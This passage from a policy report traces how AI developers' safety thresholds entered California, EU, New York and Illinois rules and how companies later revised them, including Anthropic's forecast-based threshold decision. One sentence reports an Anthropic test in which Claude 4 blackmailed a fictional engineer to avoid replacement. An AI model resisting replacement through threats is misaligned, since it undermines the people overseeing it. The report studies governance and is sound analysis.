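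Yew and Judge (2025) are more suspicious of the companies' safety work in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a conceptual paper with no sample. They criticize the "if-then commitment", a promise to add a particular safeguard if tests show a particular ability, which is how the developers' frameworks began. They argue that companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to trigger these promises but too immature to support binding law. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about California's SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In Yew and Judge's account, governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the tests more respectable and keeps voluntary promises looking sufficient.

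Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and it is consistent to think that a test is good enough to act on voluntarily but not good enough to put in a statute. Their account suggests that legislators who accept the developers' thresholds will tend to leave them voluntary. In California, however, legislators accepted the thresholds and then required companies to publish them.

### California takes up the thresholds

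After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most capable models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which reported in June 2025. A State Assembly committee considered SB 53 the following month. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) explains what the bill would do and why its author had agreed to change it.

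The bill already listed four dangerous capabilities and told large developers to publish how they tested for catastrophic risks, but it did not mention capability thresholds. The experts' report, however, had quoted company documents in which Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattack, and OpenAI said that its models were close to its "High" threshold for biology.

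Bennett quotes both passages and concludes that developers' thresholds were "ubiquitous", that they showed which risks a company put first, and that outside experts could test a model against them. The bill's author therefore agreed that developers should have to publish their thresholds, say what they would do when a model reached one, and report their test results.

This is the clearest evidence so far that developers' schemes changed a rule. The experts' report drew on the companies' documents, the committee's analysis drew on that report, and the analysis cites the companies' practice as a reason for the amendment. In MacKenzie's terms, the thresholds were effective as well as generic, because the bill would probably have been different without them. However, California borrowed the idea of using a threshold, not any particular company's definition of one.

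The thresholds survived into the law that Newsom signed in September 2025. Several other amendments did not.

| Provision | SB 53 before the July hearing | Committee amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish their own thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |
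| Minimum annual revenue for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Report to the state when a model first crosses a threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | From 2030 | No |

The borrowed $100 million revenue test did not last long. Bennett notes that Anthropic had recently used the figure in describing its own transparency proposal, but two months later the legislature had raised it to $500 million. The clause on cyberattacks also became narrower, which reduced the companies' obligations but moved the law away from their frameworks. Google's threshold, as quoted in the committee's analysis, covers models that significantly assist with high-impact attacks.

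Judging by who supported and opposed it, the bill does not look like a law the industry wrote for itself. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, so developers and their trade groups were divided.

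The committee also drew on sources outside the companies for its view of the hazards. One was the *International AI Safety Report*, by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, led by Bengio. The committee also described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. But its evidence that an AI system might resist its makers came partly from Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid replacement.

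### Europe's shrinking list

Companies had less control over the drafting in the EU, where the European Commission appointed independent chairs, most of them academics, to write the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the one on identifying and assessing risks.

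The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from these models: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. All but discrimination have a counterpart in the May 2023 paper that Bengio had signed. This suggests that researchers brought much of the list into the European process, although most of the people who wrote that paper worked for developers.

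By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four risks in every case. Discrimination had moved to a longer list of risks for them to consider, and automated research was no longer listed as a separate risk. Civil society groups protested, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that the draft made it voluntary to assess many threats to fundamental rights and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access.

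Some developers also disliked the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called its requirements unworkable in February 2025, and Meta refused to sign the final version that July, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The chairs kept the four main risks but restored a duty to look for wider risks.

The demotion of discrimination fits the idea that developers shaped the list, since none of the three main frameworks has a threshold for it. The removal of automated research is harder to explain that way, because all three companies track it. Harmful manipulation also stayed on the list, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. Perhaps the chairs mostly wanted to shorten the code. Companies had asked for that too, so they may have influenced the list without objecting to any particular item.

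### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June.

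The most distinctive details come from California, although this looks at first like a developer writing its categories into law. Both figures for harm match those in California's SB 53, and the reported phrase "creation or release" of a weapon appears in that bill. Politico also noted the resemblance to California's laws.

The draft's three dangers also differ from those in Anthropic's own framework, adding cyberattack and leaving out automated research. Anthropic took these details from California's law, possibly because legislators already knew the terms or because the state had already passed them in a contested vote.

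The word "only" gives the list much more force in Anthropic's draft than in California, where the list helps to decide what developers must tell the public. In the draft, the list would limit when the government could stop a model. A model that could help to make a chemical weapon would apparently fall outside the list, however deadly the weapon, because the draft has no catch-all category.

Evaluators would check the models and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of a listed kind. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Borrowers similarly pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Even if its payment did not depend on the results, an evaluator could still hope that a satisfied developer would hire it again.

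Safety advocates attacked the bill quickly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that Anthropic's bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some advocates were "viscerally angry". The bill would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

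These objections were mainly about the government's powers and the standard of proof. The critics and the company seem to have disagreed much less about whether pathogens, cyberattacks and uncontrollable models are dangerous. The draft is good evidence that a developer tried to shape federal law, but Congress has not adopted it, and the company was revising it within days of the leak.

### Capture, dependence or agreement

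Plenty of general evidence supports the capture account. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identify 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common are influencing how people discuss and understand AI, and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. Companies and governments most often justify these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

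That fits the fight over SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fiercely resisted the bill, although it covered only a narrow class of models. The following year, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* concluded that every leading American developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. But such resistance explains why the duties are weak better than it explains why particular dangers were chosen. A company that only wanted less regulation would have little reason to tell legislators that its product might help start a pandemic. It might do so to look responsible or to draw attention away from harms that are already happening, but neither the California analysis nor the European drafts show that this is why the gravest risks were included.

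Opposition from companies did not always succeed. California passed SB 53 against the wishes of major trade associations, and the EU completed its code without Meta. But Anthropic backed SB 53 and most of the leading developers signed the EU code, so these were not clear defeats for developers in general. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53, so the companies that fought it did get a milder law, whether or not their lobbying persuaded him.

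Policymakers' dependence on developers for information explains more of the record. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know that they lack expertise generally ask the people who have it, who in AI mostly work for companies with a stake in the answer. California's experts made a similar point in a passage that Bennett quotes, writing that developers have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. They recommended making companies disclose more of it. Committee staff then built the disclosure rule around thresholds they found in documents that companies had already published. That amendment favoured the companies' way of describing risk, whether or not anyone lobbied for it.

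Agreement on the merits best explains why the broad hazards entered policy. Academics, advocacy groups and developers all worried about engineered pathogens, and some of the evidence came from universities. The three groups had been reading and co-writing one another's papers since at least 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Even so, it suggests that legislators would probably have paid attention to biological weapons if no company had published a framework.

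The accounts explain different parts of a rule. Agreement probably explains why pathogens and cyberattacks are on the lists, and dependence explains why California asked for thresholds. Lobbying better explains what the rules do not require, such as the audits that were dropped from SB 53, but showing a direct link would take evidence of who asked for each cut and why the legislature agreed. Drafts show that the text changed but rarely record the conversations between versions.

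## Laws that let developers set their own thresholds

California's SB 53 requires the companies it regulates to write their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous model, and the state can seek a fine from a company that ignores its own threshold. This arrangement, called delegation, can give a company's text legal force without anyone copying it into a statute, so comparing the wording of laws and frameworks would miss this kind of influence. How much influence the company gets depends on what else the law specifies, such as which harms count and who checks the company's work.

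### Promises in Seoul, tiers in Brussels

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for the severe risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose the thresholds and judged whether a model had passed them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and counts the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators as the two lightest.

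The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies set the thresholds, but it gives them many more instructions. It covers models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. The chairs of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the cut-off within a few years.

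A company that signs the code must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the code's four main risks. The tiers must describe what a model can do in measurable terms, and at least one must be higher than the company's current model has reached. So if a model reaches the top tier, the company must add a higher one. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which may mean withholding or recalling the model.

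But the code does not define how much risk is acceptable. It describes the CBRN risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and each company decides what counts as significant. A company only has to confirm its framework two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it may update the framework later if it records what changed and why. This weakens the protection CSET sees in making companies set their tiers in advance, so that they cannot relax them to suit a release.

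The code provides for more disclosure to officials than to the public. The European AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, gets a developer's full framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials are therefore much better placed than outside researchers to notice if one company's tiers are laxer than another's.

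### What California fixes and what it leaves open

SB 53 is most precise about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and lists the kinds of incident that count. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can readily find elsewhere.

The law also defines precisely whom it covers. Its cut-off of 10<sup>26</sup> operations includes any later fine-tuning, and the main duties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue limit. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. A definition based on computing power can also be too narrow, because it excludes companies that reach the same abilities with less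 computing power.

The law is much vaguer about thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The California Legislature did not specify a test, a score or a minimum, but it required companies to follow their frameworks, review them every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

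The company also decides when a model has crossed a threshold. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. A company that honestly and reasonably placed a model below its threshold would not break this rule, even if later evidence showed the model had crossed it.

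A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For the smallest company with these duties, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, since modest promises are easier to keep and a strict threshold gives the attorney general more to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might well advise vague wording.

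### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act awaiting the governor's decision in late 2025 had a standard that did not depend on developers' own thresholds. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, has no such ban, limits the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

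New York's amended RAISE Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its framework requirement is slightly stricter, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, which provides for further rules, so officials may eventually specify how much detail is enough. Companies must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

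Illinois has the same definition and the same company-written thresholds, but it is also the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and lets them see unredacted documents. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the findings, and it must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

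The Illinois audit checks whether a company complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model's biology skills before release and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80. An auditor could report that the company skipped the test, or that it released a model without the safeguards after the model scored 85. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold should have been 60.

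| Text | Who has the main duties | Harms that count | What the company must disclose | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Severe risks | Safety framework | Thresholds, tests and verdict |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Four main risks, plus others the company identifies | Full framework to the AI Office; a summary to the public where necessary | Tiers and verdict, with reasons and a safety margin |
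| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk as defined in the law | Framework, changes to it and summaries of risk assessments | Thresholds, tests and verdict |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Thresholds, tests and verdict |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Thresholds, tests and verdict; an auditor checks compliance |

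The three state laws are similar enough that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national standard. A company could probably use one framework in all three states, which makes the choices in that framework more important.

### One duty, three triggers

Companies can meet the same duty with different thresholds. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written thresholds for AI help with biological weapons. The thresholds below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks and from the framework Meta published in February 2025.

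| Company | What crosses the threshold | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (lower weapons threshold) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Applies the protections it has listed for that threshold |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Puts safeguards in place before deployment |
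| Meta ("Critical") | The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stops development |

Suppose that 5% of science graduates could work out how to make a known pathogen with the tools of 2021, 25% could do it with a company's new model, and 24% could already do it with a rival's model that anyone can download. These figures are invented, but a company could easily face a similar choice between comparing its new model with older tools and comparing it with a rival's model.

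Under OpenAI's wording, the relevant gain is 20 percentage points, so the model would very likely count as High. Anthropic would probably decide similarly if the pathogen could do catastrophic damage. Under Meta's wording, the new model hardly "uniquely" enables anything, since the rival's model is almost as useful. Meta had a lower level for models that give significant help without enabling the whole scenario, so it might still have held back the release, but it would not have had to stop development.

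Meta's test focuses on the difference its own release would make, which is reasonable because withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is already free. But the standard falls whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 reasonably avoids this problem, but it will seem more and more artificial as ordinary tools improve.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 is closer to OpenAI's approach. It excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Information therefore doesn't qualify for the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides it. Someone could argue that a uniqueness test measures the wrong thing under SB 53, but that argument might fail because the clause on thresholds does not mention comparisons with other models.

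The companies' conclusions are hard to compare for the same reason. If each of the three reported that none of its models had crossed its most serious biological threshold, a reader could not tell whether one company's models were more dangerous than another's.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked how much these frameworks bind the companies that write them. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

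Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, especially in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many promises were also vague, such as that a company "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate". Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

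These percentages measure what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic controls a third of its risks. The researchers also relied on their own judgement and chose a demanding benchmark from industries with decades of experience. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since, so the ranking may have changed. The finding about loose wording will probably stay true for longer, and it matters for enforcement. If a company writes only that it "may consider" a pause, an attorney general would struggle to prove that it broke its framework.

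### The case for delegation

Speed is one reason to let companies write the thresholds. OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack about four weeks after it began to suspect so. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the final text became law only in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A threshold written into a statute could be out of date before it took effect. This argument supports leaving the details to someone who can act faster than a legislature, which could be a regulator as well as a company.

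A better reason to let companies set their own thresholds is that they know their own models best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 follows this approach by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

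Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also defend delegation as a way to learn. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. A law that makes companies publish their methods produces evidence for better laws later, because legislators could see which thresholds companies found workable and which failed.

Delegation was also politically easier. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. In SB 53's findings, the legislature described frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and New York's legislature made the same point in its act. But both legislatures added that some companies were disclosing too little.

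### The case against it

Letting companies set their own thresholds produces less useful evidence if they measure different things. Regulators can learn which frameworks work better only if they can compare them, and the biological thresholds show how difficult that would be. The EU code handles this problem better than the American laws because it requires companies to set measurable tiers for the same four risks and gives one office all the unredacted documents.

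A second problem is that companies judge themselves, often when a lucrative release depends on the result. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits address much of that criticism, but they would not catch a company that faithfully applied a threshold that was too high.

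The laws constrain the thresholds indirectly in one way. All three states make companies describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But the industry consensus comes from the same companies that set the thresholds. If every company adopted a weak threshold for help with biological weapons, this requirement would do little to correct it unless an outside standard set a better one. The EU code has a similar problem, since its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best. The code partly avoids this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

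### Early lessons from implementation

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These elements give people information about a company's models but don't limit the models' capabilities, so the laws depend heavily on someone using that information.

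Implementation has barely begun. Neither New York nor Illinois can yet enforce its law. In California, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list basic questions for the state to settle: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail required will largely determine how much the state delegates to companies. A company that can satisfy officials with a page of general principles keeps nearly all the discretion, and the attorney general will have little to check unless officials expect named tests and numerical results.

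The Carnegie report also says that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and a plan for AI that automates AI research, a risk missing from the law's list of harms. These criticisms carry some weight because they come from supporters. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, helped lead the expert group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since moved to Anthropic. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

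That office's first annual summary of incidents, with names removed, is due on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must report by the same date on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Neither the office nor the department has to assess whether the companies set their thresholds at the right level.

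## How developers revise schemes that others rely on

Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks even where the law makes companies follow them, as in California. Their past revisions therefore show how companies behave when a risk category can delay a product or lead to a fine. If companies wanted only to describe hazards accurately, their revisions should mostly follow new evidence about hazards. A company trying to avoid a delay or fine would be more likely to revise a threshold shortly before it applied.

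### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Developer | Change | Related rule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework tracks persuasion | The White House commitments did not list it |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Version 2 allows weaker safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | The Seoul commitments made no exception for rivals |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 drops persuasion and adds a clause on rivals | The EU's draft code listed manipulation |
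| May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 narrows a security standard | No law set that standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3 adds harmful manipulation | The EU's finished code listed it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3 drops the original promise to pause | California's SB 53 was in force but required no pause |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Two revisions to the automated-research threshold | State laws did not list automated research |

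OpenAI's persuasion category limited the release of a model shortly before the company removed the category. In February 2025 OpenAI kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Two months later it removed persuasion from the framework and left the problem to its other policies. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, told *Fortune* that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

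The timing is consistent with OpenAI dropping the category because it had become inconvenient, or because the company had tried and failed to measure persuasion well enough. OpenAI was not following the regulators, since the European drafters had kept manipulation on their list a month earlier.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the EU finished its code, which Google signed. DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research on how AI systems manipulate people, and its staff had helped to put persuasion on the list of dangerous capabilities in May 2023. The company's interest therefore predates the code, but the code may have led it to turn a research topic into a published threshold, which it still marks as exploratory.

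In April 2025, OpenAI also said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, and no law or code required either one. The reasoning is similar to that behind Meta's "uniquely enable" test and has a similar drawback, because the least careful company can lower the standard for the others.

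Some revisions are easy to miss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's summary of its 2025 changes did not mention that it had narrowed a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Claude Opus 4. The revised standard no longer covered some employees who might steal a model they already had access to. Anthropic treated the change as a matter of scope, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute. The hazard had not changed in those eight days, although the company may have learned while preparing the protections that the original standard was impractical.

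The February 2026 revision went much further, dropping Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not put protections in place in time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never reach a moment that set off an alarm.

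California's law was in force by then, but it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the promise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to both the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Anthropic wrote with California's law in mind. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. A company can therefore probably rewrite its well-known voluntary policy without changing much of what a state can enforce.

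Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to two of the company's thresholds, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) had agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Six months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the automated research threshold in that way.

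### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its newest models on 9 November. In that day's system card, Anthropic said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

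Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains why the two statements are compatible. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, but the threshold is also met if the company expects the pace of AI progress to double. The system card covered one model, while the filing covered the company's pace, including models it had not yet released.

A good reason to count expected progress is that a benchmark shows models are improving faster only after the research that produced them is over. A company that waited for such results might be well past the threshold before it took the precautions that the threshold requires.

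The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

Anthropic changed the wording of the filing within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. In the 10 November version, it announced the decision and removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

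Investors therefore learned of the decision from a document that could expose the company to lawsuits if it was misleading. That may explain why the company kept revising it. Some investors may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that do the same, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, the company was reporting a danger and progress towards a commercial goal in the same sentence. This does not show that either motive affected the decision.

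### METR's assessment

Anthropic had also let outsiders examine its evidence. A small METR team spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

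The "twice as fast" estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if they include other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

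METR and Anthropic's policy also measure doubling against different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy compares it with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Progress could therefore double by one measure and not the other. METR's finding makes Anthropic's decision more credible, but it does not settle whether the threshold was met.

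Anthropic's own figures had been close to the threshold since the summer. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

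METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the November assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

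The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, since nobody can measure research speed to within 2%. But the public heard "not yet", which alone gave little idea how near the company was to its own threshold. Whatever the law requires, a threshold gives the public a good warning only if the company also reports how close it is and how uncertain it is.

METR's judgement of Mythos 5.2 itself was closer to Anthropic's. METR (2026) considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. The evaluators recorded these observations on 23 September, before they finished the broader assessment.

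### A limit on how well models predict text

Less than two weeks after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI proposed a measure that might depend less on a company's judgement. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage.

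The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives the token that comes next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and developers average this over many tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. "Perplexity" expresses the same quantity on another scale, and its natural logarithm is the loss.

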